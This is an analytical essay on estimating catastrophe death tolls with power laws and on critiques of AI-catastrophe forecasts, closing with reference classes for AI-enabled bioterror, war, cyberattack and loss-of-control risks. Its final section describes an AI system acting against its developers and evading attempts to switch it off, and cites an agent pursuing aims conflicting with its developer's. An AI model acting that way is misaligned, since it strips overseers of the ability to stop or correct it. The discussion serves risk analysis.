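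Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering errors about errors. An estimated standard deviation may be wrong by some percentage, that percentage may itself be wrong, and so on. In the simplest version, each layer of doubt raises or lowers the standard deviation by the same percentage, with equal probability. With 25 layers of 1%, the variance grows by only 0.25%, but the chance of exceeding five of the original standard deviations nearly doubles, and the chance of exceeding ten becomes about 3,300 times as large. With 25 layers of 10%, the chance of exceeding five becomes about 5,300 times as large, or roughly 1 in 660. (The captions in the book attach these two sets of results to the wrong percentages.)

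If the percentage error stays constant through endless layers, the variance becomes infinite. Taleb concludes from this that forecasters need power laws, or at least distributions with infinite variance, "regardless of observations of past data", which is too strong as a general rule. With a finite number of layers, every moment is finite, so the tail only resembles a power law. If the first error is 20% and each later one is a tenth smaller than the last, even endless layers raise the variance by only about a quarter. The argument is a good reason to widen forecasts, but how much depends on how quickly the errors shrink.

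### The objections to Weitzman

Weitzman's dismal theorem combines the heavy predicted tail with the assumption that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. The expected benefit of passing one certain unit to the future is then infinite. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2010) argues that the value of an extra unit should have some upper limit, perhaps a multiple of the value people place on a human life. With such a limit, the expected benefit is finite, and a thin-tailed forecast can even justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one. But the limit doesn't change the probability of a disaster of a given size, so the forecast still has a heavy tail.

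Pindyck is also unconvinced that the forecast must have a heavy tail, since some climate models produce thin ones and he knows of no data that could show which is right. To show how much the choice matters, he compares two distributions that both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C of warming. The chance of more than 20°C is 1.7% under the power law and 0.0045% under the exponential.

Other critics focus on the prior. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, points out that the predicted tail is heavy because Weitzman's prior for the scale already has a heavy tail. Powers and Xu prove that a pool of exponential distributions likewise has a heavy tail only if the distribution of scales does. One argument for Weitzman's prior is that someone who knows nothing about a scale should have the same beliefs whatever the units. But Millner notes that the principle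 of maximum entropy, another common way to represent ignorance, leads to an exponential prior. With that prior for the average death toll of an exponential process, the predicted death toll of the first event does not have a power-law tail.

Weitzman acknowledges that a prior with a light enough tail removes the infinite result, but replies that the answer then depends heavily on the details of the prior. That reply is convincing for the first event. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to every tenfold range of the average toll, from one death to a billion. The chance that the first event kills more than a million people is then 31%, but it falls to 11% if the range stops at ten million. Before the process has produced any events, the forecaster has only general knowledge to justify either limit.

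Nordhaus thinks such knowledge is often available. Scientists' estimates of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles come mainly from physics, and he uses 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue for a maximum of about 12°C. A firm maximum rules out a power law that continues forever. The size of the population is an even firmer maximum for death tolls, but it is far too high to determine the chance that a new process kills a million people.

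Nordhaus also disputes how Weitzman combined studies. Weitzman averaged the 95th percentiles from 22 studies of this warming and got 7°C. Nordhaus objects that this average might be a good prediction of what the next study will report, but that it exaggerates the uncertainty about the warming itself if the studies contain independent evidence. In his example, one group of 10 observations and another of 10,000 are used to estimate the same average. The mean of the two groups' upper limits is about 18 times as large as the upper limit calculated from all the observations together.

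Weitzman's reply addresses an earlier version of the critique, Nordhaus's *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He argues that most of the 22 studies use different models and methods, so it is better to treat them as competing accounts than as repeated measurements. Averaging their distributions is right if one of the accounts is correct and nobody knows which, but if all the studies measure the same thing, it is right to combine their evidence instead. Someone forecasting a new kind of catastrophe needs to average over the possible processes before the first event, then combine the evidence from events once they begin.

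### Ten events from one process

Suppose again that a new process has exponentially distributed death tolls, with an average that is equally likely to be 10,000, 100,000 or a million. The average is the same for all its events. Treating each event as an independent draw from the mixture of the three distributions gives the right probabilities for any single event, but the wrong ones for a series of events.

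Of ten events, we should expect 1.2 to kill more than a million people each, whether or not the events share an average. If each event were a separate draw from the mixture, the chance of at least one that large would be 73%, and the chance of five or more would be 0.4%. With a shared average, these chances are 33% and 10%, so having no events that large and having five or more are both more likely.

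A shared average also means that early events provide evidence about later ones. If the average toll is m, the probability density of ten particular tolls that add up to T is

m^(−10) e^(−T/m)

Suppose ten events have killed 100,000 people in total. The data favour an average of 10,000 deaths per event over an average of 100,000 by the ratio of their densities, which is 10^10 × e^(−9), or about 1.2 million to one. They favour 10,000 over an average of a million by about five thousand trillion to one.

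The table gives the chance that the next event kills more than a million people, given different numbers of past events that averaged 10,000 deaths. The last column uses the prior that gives equal weight to every tenfold range, which yields no prediction before the first event.

| Events so far | Three possible averages | Any average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 8 | none |
| 1 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 101 |
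| 2 | 1 in 3,900 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 5 | 1 in 22 million | 1 in 4 million |
| 10 | 1 in 27 billion | 1 in 26 billion |

In the last column, the predicted tail is still a power law, but after ten events its alpha is 10, so the tail is no longer heavy in practice. The choice of prior hardly matters by then, though it matters a lot for the first event. Weitzman's point that no finite amount of data removes the problem depends on losses that can grow without limit. Death tolls have a limit, so a fairly small number of events can be enough to remove it.

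These tiny chances assume that the process is stable. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the process changes before the eleventh event, and that its new average is again equally likely to be any of the three. The chance of more than a million deaths is then about 1 in 800. Nearly all of that risk comes from a possible change in the process, and the first ten events provide little evidence about whether it will change. A pathogen that mutates or a weapon that engineers keep improving may change before its eleventh event.

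They also assume that the process has a thin tail. If its death tolls instead followed a power law above 1,000 deaths with an alpha of 0.5, ten events would total 100,000 deaths or fewer about one time in five, and the next event would still have a 3% chance of killing more than a million people. Ten modest disasters are therefore only weak evidence against a heavy tail, although they are strong evidence against a large average if the process is exponential.

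### Selection by severity

A more basic problem with treating a new process as one more draw from a catastrophe catalogue is that the catalogue includes only processes that became catastrophic. Steinhardt, for example, left out technological disasters because they killed far fewer people. The right comparison for a new technology is all technologies, most of which have never caused a catastrophe.

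Suppose there are 300 processes. Three are the ones in the example above, and the other 297 have exponentially distributed death tolls with a mean of 100. If a catalogue includes only events with more than 10,000 deaths, the 297 will practically never appear in it. A forecaster who uses only the catalogue will think there are three processes.

| Population for the new process | First event above 1 million deaths | Same chance, if the event is known to have passed 10,000 |
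|---|---|---|
| The three catastrophic processes, counted equally | 12% | 16% |
| The three catastrophic processes, weighted by their number of events | 0.37% | 0.9% |
| All 300 processes, counted equally | 0.12% | 16% |

Including the harmless processes makes the predicted chance of a huge first event 100 times smaller. But it makes no difference to the forecast once the event has killed more than 10,000 people, because that rules out the 297 harmless processes. A catalogue of catastrophes can therefore help predict how much worse a disaster will get after it has passed the catalogue's threshold. To estimate the chance that a new process will reach the threshold, a forecaster also needs a record of processes that stayed below it.

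Selection also makes mild processes look deadlier. If a process has exponentially distributed death tolls with a mean of 2,000, about one event in 150 exceeds 10,000 deaths. Those events average 12,000 deaths, so someone who simply averages the tolls in the catalogue will think the process is six times as deadly as it is.

No surviving catalogue can include an event that killed everyone, however likely such events were, because nobody would be left to compile it. This selection effect matters little for estimating the chance of a million deaths, but it makes the absence of human extinction from the record only weak evidence that extinction is unlikely.

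If the population is all technologies, the predicted chance of a huge first event depends on how finely the forecaster divides them. Adding another 300 harmless inventions, such as the zip and the ballpoint pen, halves that chance. The additions are irrelevant if the forecaster already knows that the new technology is more dangerous than these. A better population would be technologies that looked similarly dangerous before anyone knew how many people they would kill, including those whose dangers never materialised. This list is harder to compile than a list of catastrophes, because historians have less reason to record feared disasters that didn't happen.

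## Forecasts of AI catastrophe that rest on pooled history

Several forecasters have used records of past catastrophes to estimate the chance that AI causes one. They rely on those records to different degrees, so a spurious power law would undermine some of their conclusions and barely affect others.

### Steinhardt's base rate and his addition for AI

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt estimates a 5% chance that a catastrophe will kill 10% of humanity in the next 25 years, and expects AI to add another ten percentage points. He got the 5% by extending the line fitted to famines, wars and epidemics together, and the ten points by comparing AI with past causes of catastrophe.

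Only the 5% estimate depends on the pooled tail. Counting the two recorded events above 10% in about 2,250 years lowers it to 2.2%. The steeper slope of the events since 1500 implies one such catastrophe every 20,000 years, which lowers it to about 0.1%. With the ten points for AI added, the total is 12% using the first estimate or 10% using the second, down from 15%.

This assumes that Steinhardt would have added ten points whatever the base rate. His wording suggests so, since he adds points rather than multiplying the rate. But a forecaster willing to add ten points to 5% might hesitate to add as many to 0.1%. If AI instead triples the risk, the total at the lowest base rate is only about 0.4%.

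Steinhardt argues that being a new technology can't by itself put AI's risk far above the base rate, because people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe on this scale. He therefore looks for features that AI shares with the causes of human catastrophes and species extinctions, such as self-replicating organisms that their victims haven't adapted to and coordinated groups of people seeking resources or power. AI systems can copy themselves, adapt quickly to new data and be trained to coordinate, and they may seek power. He weighs these features against the record of other technologies and the help AI might give with famines and climate change.

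This argument uses the cause of each catastrophe but not the slope of the pooled tail, so it does not depend on the power law being real. Splitting the catalogue by cause makes the argument more specific. Both events above 10% are plagues, so at that size the record supports the worry about self-replication better than the worry about coordinated groups, unless the higher death toll estimates for some ancient wars are correct.

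Steinhardt's argument is weakest in its step from shared features to ten percentage points. He identifies what the causes of past catastrophes had in common, but estimating a probability requires knowing what share of all self-replicators or coordinated groups caused a catastrophe. Most did not, and he explains why in the case of extinctions. Predators rarely wipe out their prey, because prey evolve defences and a predator that exhausts its prey starves. The exceptions are predators that enter a new environment and feed on several species. These traits help in judging whether AI resembles the exceptions, but they don't provide a numerical estimate.

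### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) compares several reference classes for the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks, causes human extinction. The table gives his estimates for a 50-year period. He calculates their geometric mean by averaging the logarithms of their odds, so estimates close to zero lower it much more than they would lower an ordinary mean.

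| Reference class | Range | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | 0–67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Known human extinction risks | 0–0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.61–6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Existing AI systems | 0–0.10% | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Product defects | almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% | 0.065% |

He gives most weight to the arrival of a more capable species, followed by known extinction risks. The overall mean is about 4% if he averages the classes in the ordinary way and 0.03% if he uses the geometric mean. (The geometric mean for existing AI systems exceeds the top of its range, so at least one of those figures must be wrong. He calls the fits behind that class tenuous and poor.)

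The class of known extinction risks combines bioterrorism and biological warfare with asteroids, supernovae, nuclear war and other threats. The highest estimate in the class, 0.056%, comes from a power law for bioterrorism that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie published. Under that power law, each attack has a 0.00112% chance of killing eight billion people, and Freitas-Groff assumes one attack a year for 50 years. The 0.00112% figure matches an alpha of 0.5 starting from a single death, so the extrapolation spans almost ten orders of magnitude.

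The earlier estimate of alpha for people killed or injured in 19 chemical and biological attacks was also 0.5, with a standard error of 0.2. Raising alpha by one standard error, to 0.7, cuts the 50-year chance of extinction from 0.056% to 0.0006%, and lowering it to 0.3 raises the chance to about 5%. If the exponent comes from those attacks, pooling different causes matters at this step, because a pathogen can spread from person to person and poison gas can't.

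Freitas-Groff estimates each threat separately and then averages the results. He doesn't fit a single curve across the threats, so combining them can't produce a spurious power law. But the average still depends mostly on extrapolated tails. If all the threats counted equally, the two estimates for biological attacks would make up about three quarters of it.

The asteroid figure looks wrong for a different reason. Freitas-Groff estimates the yearly chance of an asteroid large enough to threaten mass extinction at one in 1.5 million, but elsewhere puts the rate of all mass extinctions at one per 100 million years. He probably entered a chance per century as a chance per year. Correcting this would leave the maximum of 0.056% unchanged and lower the average only slightly.

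If the power laws for biological attacks greatly exaggerate the risk, correcting them would barely change the overall estimate of 4%, because nearly all of it comes from other classes. The estimate of 0.03%, a geometric mean, would change more. If known extinction risks had a quarter of the weight in that mean, making them a thousand times smaller would cut it to about 0.006%.

Freitas-Groff gives two reasons for using this class: AGI is one of many things that people have argued could cause human extinction, and the class indicates how hard it is to kill everyone by any means. But he expects its estimates to be too low for AGI, because a system that pursues goals is more likely than an accident to kill everyone. A forecaster who agrees can't treat AGI as just another member of the class.

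The class of more capable species has a similar problem. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by other primates, so he also averages that share over the eight species of great apes, which gives 6.3%, and over about 450 species of primates, which gives 0.11%. These averages pool one species that caused a mass extinction with many that caused none. They are appropriate only if a forecaster has no idea which of those species AGI would resemble.

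For threatening inventions, he starts from a prior that, after n inventions without an extinction, gives an estimated probability of 0.5/(n + 1) that the next one causes extinction. Seven inventions give 6.3% and 81 give 0.6%, close to the two ends of his range. The estimate therefore depends mainly on how finely he divides the inventions, not on a fitted tail.

### From smaller events to extinction

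Vasco Grilo relies much more directly on fitted tails. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, he measures the share of humanity that conflicts killed in each year from 1400 to 2000. The share was just under 1% in the worst year, so he has to extrapolate the fitted tail a hundredfold to reach extinction.

He first fitted 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of years. The median yearly chance of extinction across them was zero, the mean was 0.6% and the 95th percentile was 5%. Because the results varied so much, he gave more weight to power laws fitted to smaller and smaller portions of the tail.

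| Years used for the fit | Yearly chance that conflict kills everyone |
|---|---|
| Worst 48% | about 1 in 8,000 |
| Those with deaths above about 0.1% of humanity | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Worst 32 years | 1 in 110 billion |

The estimate drops sharply because the tail bends steeply down at about 0.1% of humanity. Grilo considers 32 years a large enough sample and concludes that the risk is astronomically low. He found similarly tiny chances for terrorist attacks. He thinks only extraordinary evidence could justify assigning an AI, biological or nuclear conflict a decent chance of causing extinction.

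The 32 years provide much less evidence than 32 independent observations would. The worst years fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, during the Thirty Years' War. If most of the 32 come from that war, the slope mainly describes how one war's toll varied from year to year rather than how wars differ in size.

Their rank also depends on a correction for missing records. Peter Brecke, who compiled the catalogue, guessed what share of deaths it records in each period. Grilo's version of those guesses multiplies the death tolls of the Thirty Years' War by 11 or 12. Without the correction, the worst years are those of the world wars. The catalogue is least complete outside Europe, so a war in central Europe probably needs a smaller correction than most.

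We would expect a pool of thin-tailed processes to produce a bend, so a spurious power law would support Grilo's low estimate for the kinds of war on record. It would give less support to his claim about future wars, because the bend in such a pool marks the limit of the largest process so far, and a new weapon could add a larger process.

Stephen Clare fitted a power law to wars and estimated about a 1% chance of an extinction-level war this century. Grilo responded in *Can a war cause human extinction?*, where he estimated a yearly chance of about one in 16 trillion. In the comments, Clare accepted that his figure was too high but thought Grilo had overcorrected. He argued that globalisation and new weapons had changed how large wars can become, and that successive years of one war are not independent. He also doubted any method that made extinction so unlikely in a world with 12,000 nuclear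 warheads.

Grilo replied that the number was a starting point based on history, not his final estimate. He added that a power law fitted to yearly deaths gave almost the same risk as Clare's power law for whole wars, about 0.012% a year. This similarity resolves the concern about using yearly deaths for that model, but not for the much steeper fits to the worst years.

Ryan Greenblatt objected to Grilo's use of the median to combine the distributions. Across the best 100 distributions, the median yearly chance of extinction was one in 16 trillion, but the mean was 0.13%, about 20 billion times as high. Greenblatt argued that if the data can't distinguish between several models of the tail, the forecaster should use something close to the mean. If nine equally plausible models give a chance of zero and a tenth gives 0.1%, the overall chance is 0.01%, but the median is zero.

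Grilo defended the median partly because it had done better than the mean at combining people's forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting website. That is weak support for using it to combine models of which at most one is correct. But the simple mean gives equal weight to distributions that come from a software library and may not be equally plausible. For instance, a model with a 5% yearly chance of extinction will usually predict many years in which conflict kills more than 1% of humanity, and Grilo's data contain no such years. Greenblatt's argument supports a mean weighted by plausibility, though a few heavy-tailed models could still dominate it.

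### Extrapolating from small AI disasters

Grilo has also fitted a power law to Metaculus forecasts of small AI catastrophes, which gave a 0.004% chance that an AI malfunction causes human extinction before 2100. He warns that power laws tend to overstate such risks, because they make a rise from 8 to 16 billion deaths as likely as a rise from 4 to 8 billion. The true probability of a death toll larger than the world's population is zero.

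The warning is correct for a single process that grows through every intermediate size. But most small disasters may come from ordinary malfunctions, while extinction might require an AI system that deliberately works against people. In that case, a fit dominated by small disasters could greatly understate the risk of extinction, as it does when one heavy tail is mixed with lighter ones.

Forecasts collected in *Probability of AI-caused disaster* fit this explanation. Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction kills at least 100 people or costs $1 billion before 2032, and a 25% chance of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. If we consider only the deaths, these figures imply an alpha of about 0.75. Extrapolating to eight billion deaths with that alpha gives a 0.0002% chance of extinction. Yet Metaculus forecasters also gave a 2% chance that AI reduces humanity to fewer than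 5,000 people by 2100, which is 10,000 times higher and can't be explained by the longer period.

Some of these forecasts are too inconsistent for any curve to fit. On the prediction market Manifold, traders gave a 55% chance that an AI disaster kills at least 1,000 people before 2029 and a 56% chance that one kills at least 10,000, although the second event can't be more likely than the first.

Metaculus forecasters also expect different tails for different causes. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), the current forecast is a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity would kill at least 95%. The equivalent forecasts were 10% for biological catastrophes and 5% for nuclear ones when Grilo cited them. These three forecasts correspond to alphas of about 0.5, 1.0 and 1.3. Using a single curve for all three causes would hide a difference that the forecasters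 consider large. However, their AI forecast has been unstable, and was 50% in Grilo's earlier collection.

In another exchange, Grilo extrapolated from extinction back to smaller catastrophes. A forecaster's rough numbers implied a 6% chance that AI causes extinction within ten years. Grilo used an exponent of 1.60 from fits to battle deaths, which implies that a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity has a 2.5% chance of killing everyone. The forecaster's 6% would then require a 239% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10%, which is impossible.

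That contradiction probably comes from confusing two exponents. Published fits to wars mostly put alpha between 0.5 and 0.75, so 1.60 is almost certainly the density exponent. The correct alpha would then be 0.60, which gives a 25% chance of growing tenfold and requires only a 24% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10%.

The forecaster rejected the power law, expecting a superintelligent AI to kill either everyone or no one. *The curve of AI death* instead recommends starting from the kind of power law seen in plagues, conflicts and financial disasters. It considers the arguments for a nearly all-or-nothing outcome too speculative to justify moving far from that power law.

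A pooled history can't settle this disagreement. A catalogue contains intermediate sizes partly because it mixes many processes, and any one of those processes can still be close to all-or-nothing. In the simple epidemic model above, an outbreak in which each person infects more than one other on average either dies out early or spreads without limit. A forecaster who expects an all-or-nothing outcome from AI still needs reasons for that view, but they have to be about AI rather than the slope of past death tolls.

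### A power law across kinds of threat

More recently, the blogger titotal used a power law to argue, in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026), that high estimates of extinction risk are mistaken. The post simulates an evaluator who ranks 100 threats by their chance of causing extinction. The true chances follow a power law with an alpha of 1 and a minimum of one in ten million. The evaluator's estimates have random errors, and about a third of them are more than 100 times too high or too low.

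The threat with the highest estimated chance of causing extinction usually ranks first because that chance has been greatly overestimated. In the median simulation, the estimate is about 60,000 times too high. This is an extreme case of the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the highest of several uncertain estimates to be too high.

titotal justifies the power law by pointing out that the sizes of earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks follow one, but acknowledges that this evidence is weak, because each of those patterns holds within one kind of threat and the simulation requires a pattern across kinds.

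The conclusion nevertheless depends little on the power law. With an alpha of 1, 90% of the true chances lie within a factor of ten of the minimum, so the errors are much larger than the differences between threats. The median overestimate would be about 25,000 times if the true chances instead followed a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, which is roughly the spread among Freitas-Groff's known extinction risks without the two smallest. If the true chances varied as much as the errors do, it would still be about 3,000 times.

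The size of the errors matters more than the number of threats. titotal finds that reducing the errors' standard deviation from two orders of magnitude to one cuts the overestimate about a hundredfold, while ranking ten threats instead of 100 still leaves it at about a thousandfold. A bias shared by all the estimates doesn't change which threat ranks first, but it does change the size of the overestimate. Even if the evaluator underestimates threats a thousandfold on average, the estimate for the top one is still about ten times too high.

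The argument is relevant to AI because AI risk is harder to estimate than, say, the risk of nuclear war. In a version with 50 speculative threats and 50 better-understood ones, the top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one, but was really about a quarter as dangerous. This is a good reason to distrust a ranking based on guesses. It doesn't show that any particular estimate for AI is 50,000 times too high, since that depends on how much evidence supports the estimate.

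### Whether AI extinction has a reference class

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that human extinction caused by AI differs too much from anything in the past to have a usable reference class. They consider animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, and argue that none of these shows whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

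They contrast AI with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relationship between energy and frequency to estimate how often large ones occur. This extrapolation stays within one kind of physical event. Physics and data from nuclear tests also indicate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. A pooled list of wars and plagues combines different kinds of events and provides no separate evidence of where an AI catastrophe would begin.

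Narayanan and Kapoor regard estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe as guesses because no reference class or reliable theory supports them. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while the median forecaster with a strong track record gave 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

Track records can't show whose estimates of very small risks to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. With a standard logarithmic score, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. Someone who greatly exaggerates very small risks could therefore have an excellent record on everyday questions.

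Narayanan and Kapoor's objection doesn't depend on whether the pooled power law is spurious, and it applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. If past disasters are no evidence about losing control of AI, they support neither Grilo's 0.004% nor Steinhardt's ten percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on reasons why estimates might be too high because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI development.

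The essay recommends policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked why, given the uncertainty, they shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. The reader also questioned the confidence behind the essay's claim that restricting AI would probably increase the risk. This is a fair criticism of the policy advice, though it doesn't provide the missing reference class.

Freitas-Groff had already addressed a related worry, that each side will pick the reference class that suits it. He answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows which one a forecaster must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. For AI, the high estimates depend heavily on the comparison with humans' effect on other species. Comparing classes makes the disagreement clearer, but it doesn't show whether AI would affect humans as humans affected mammoths.

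In September 2026, an estimate of a one-in-ten chance of extinction drew wide public debate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compared it to Boeing's head of safety warning passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Boeing could check such a figure against crash records and tests of the aircraft's parts. Superintelligent AI has no comparable record, and fitting the data on past wars and plagues more closely would not provide one.

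## Choosing a reference class for an AI-enabled harm

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe on the scale of the great plagues and wars, but it could cause one through an epidemic or a war, and both have long historical records. A forecaster can use those records to estimate the features that AI leaves unchanged, and estimate those it changes separately. This replaces one very hard choice of reference class with several easier ones.

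### Four steps

The forecaster first describes the causal path from what an AI system does (or helps someone do) to the resulting deaths, then finds the stage that limits the death toll. In an epidemic, that stage is usually the spread of the disease and people's response to it, because an outbreak of almost any size can start from a few infections.

The forecaster then asks whether AI changes how often events start, how large they grow, or both. If events start twice as often, the exceedance rate doubles at every size. If events grow more readily, the rate rises most at the largest sizes.

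The last step is to borrow only the parts of the older record that AI leaves unchanged. If AI makes epidemics start more often but doesn't affect how they spread, the forecaster can keep the old distribution of death tolls and needs a new estimate only for the frequency. (Medicine and travel have changed too, so the old distribution may need adjusting for reasons unrelated to AI.)

### An epidemic started with AI help

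In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records how likely a human-caused epidemic was to kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The participants also estimated this probability under 13 hypothetical advances in large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and under several safeguards.

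| Assumption | Median expert's chance for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| LLMs match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| LLMs enable half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most participants expected LLMs to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. If the forecasts are taken literally, the median expert's estimate should then have risen to 1.5%. But Parry, Williams and colleagues later put a similar question to 77 forecasters and experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median was again 0.3%. The people and the wording were different, but the forecasters may also have doubted that a written test predicts success in a laboratory.

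A trial gave some support to that doubt. Its 153 novice participants had eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks. The completion rate for all three was 5.2% among those with access to LLMs and 6.6% among those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. After learning this, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak to 0.2%. Their median would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with LLMs and 5% without. The trial used models from summer 2025, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

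These surveys cover how often epidemics pass a certain size, but the forecaster also needs a distribution of death tolls above that size. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) combines the two in a model of attacks by individuals or very small groups. An epidemic here means an outbreak that kills at least 10,000 people. In the scenario with AI help, AI teaches laboratory skills and helps plan the attack.

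| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance that a released virus causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Median deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

AI help raises the number of capable people elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people have less training in biology and Righetti considers them less likely to attempt an attack. The death toll stays the same because Righetti takes it from natural pandemics, mainly from Marani and colleagues' analysis.

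The figure of 14,000 deaths, which Righetti calls an expected number, is the median of the simulations. Their 90% interval runs from 1,200 to 305,000. If the simulated values are roughly lognormal, their mean, which is the true expected number, is about 60,000.

The model still needs reference classes, but it uses a separate one for each stage. To estimate how many capable attackers would overcome practical obstacles, Righetti considers attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (263 of 581 succeeded), sophisticated heists (18 of 23) and plots to assassinate US presidents (2 of 32). The success rates range from 6% to 78%, so the estimate depends heavily on which class is chosen. But a wrong choice distorts only the frequency of epidemics, not the tail.

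The borrowed tail matters more as the death toll being estimated gets larger. Published values of alpha for past epidemics run from about 0.34 to 0.62. If those power laws hold from 100,000 deaths upwards, between 6% and 21% of epidemics that pass 100,000 deaths go on to pass 10 million. If the annual chance of an epidemic passing 100,000 deaths is 0.3%, one that passes 10 million comes once in 1,600 to 5,800 years. If the annual chance is 1.5%, it comes five times as often. For epidemics that pass a billion deaths, the lowest and highest alpha give rates that differ thirteenfold.

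The death tolls of deliberate epidemics may not have the same tail as those of natural ones. Righetti notes that attackers might choose the viruses that are easiest to make over the deadliest, though they would also avoid the mildest. The experts Righetti surveyed thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the historical data imply. Excluding epidemics that large lowers most estimates of the average toll from 1–4.5 million deaths to 0.4–1.1 million.

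If AI also helped people discover new viruses, Righetti's median would rise to 50,000 deaths a year. Natural pandemics would then also be a poor guide to the death toll, because a virus found with AI might not spread or kill like those in the record.

### A war escalated by AI

The toll of a war depends mainly on how far governments escalate and what weapons they have. AI could affect both how often wars start, for instance by giving leaders a false warning of an attack, and how they grow. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) discusses autonomous weapons that make lethal decisions without human oversight.

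Clauset's record of wars between states (51 above 7,061 battle deaths in 181 years, with an alpha of 0.53) is a decent baseline for both. The next table compares that baseline with two hypothetical cases, one in which AI doubles how often wars start and one in which AI leaves that rate unchanged but makes wars escalate more readily, lowering alpha to 0.43.

| Battle deaths exceeded | Baseline | Twice as many wars | Alpha of 0.43 |
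|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | once in 14 years | once in 7 years | once in 11 years |
| 10 million | once in 170 years | once in 83 years | once in 80 years |
| 100 million | once in 560 years | once in 280 years | once in 220 years |

The second effect would be very hard to detect in time. At the baseline rate, about six wars would exceed the threshold in twenty years, so the standard error of alpha would be about 0.2, twice the change we would be looking for.

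We can't estimate the size of either effect from the historical record. The yearly growth factors in the model by Clauset and colleagues come from wars in which people made the decisions. If AI systems made some of those decisions in minutes, the old factors, and the heavy tail they produce, might no longer apply. The record also contains no full-scale war between nuclear powers.

New data may not fill this gap. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests a set of rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. The rules discarded a case of military AI targeting because existing regulations exclude military uses. A monitoring system that follows those regulations would therefore miss the incidents most relevant to war.

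### Failure of infrastructure after a cyberattack

When a cyberattack cuts off electricity or water, the number of deaths depends mostly on whether engineers restore the service before hospitals and households run out of reserves. AI could increase both the number of attacks and the number of operators that each attack hits. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, describes a model Anthropic unveiled in April 2026 that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. The report also points out that more than 80% of deployments depend on three companies' models, so a single defect could cause failures in many places at once.

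Blackouts and cyber incidents are well recorded, but their size is measured in customers, victims or dollars. A forecaster estimating deaths has to convert these measures. If deaths rise as the kth power of the number of victims, a tail exponent of alpha for victims becomes alpha/k for deaths. A k of 2 might be right if larger outages also last longer. The alpha of 0.70 to 0.85 that Henderson and colleagues found for cyber incidents would then become 0.35 to 0.43 for deaths.

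Nobody has the data to estimate k for long outages, and k may not be constant. Few people die while backup generators have fuel, but deaths could rise sharply once it runs out. Engineers' estimates of repair times and reserves are therefore more useful than the tail of the distribution of past blackouts. Forecasters can still reasonably use past incidents to estimate how often attackers get into control systems, provided they adjust for AI.

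### Loss of control over AI systems

On this path, an AI system acts against people's intentions, evades their attempts to stop it, and obtains the means to kill large numbers of them. The second stage is probably the limiting one, because a system that people can switch off in time causes limited harm.

Recent incidents give some evidence about the first stage. Gomez and colleagues include one in which an autonomous agent pursued aims that conflicted with its developer's. Under their rules, this incident rated an alert, one level below escalation. Older records give some evidence about the third stage, because a pathogen or a nuclear weapon has much the same effect whoever uses it. No comparable record exists for the second stage with a highly capable system, and forecasters disagree most about that stage.

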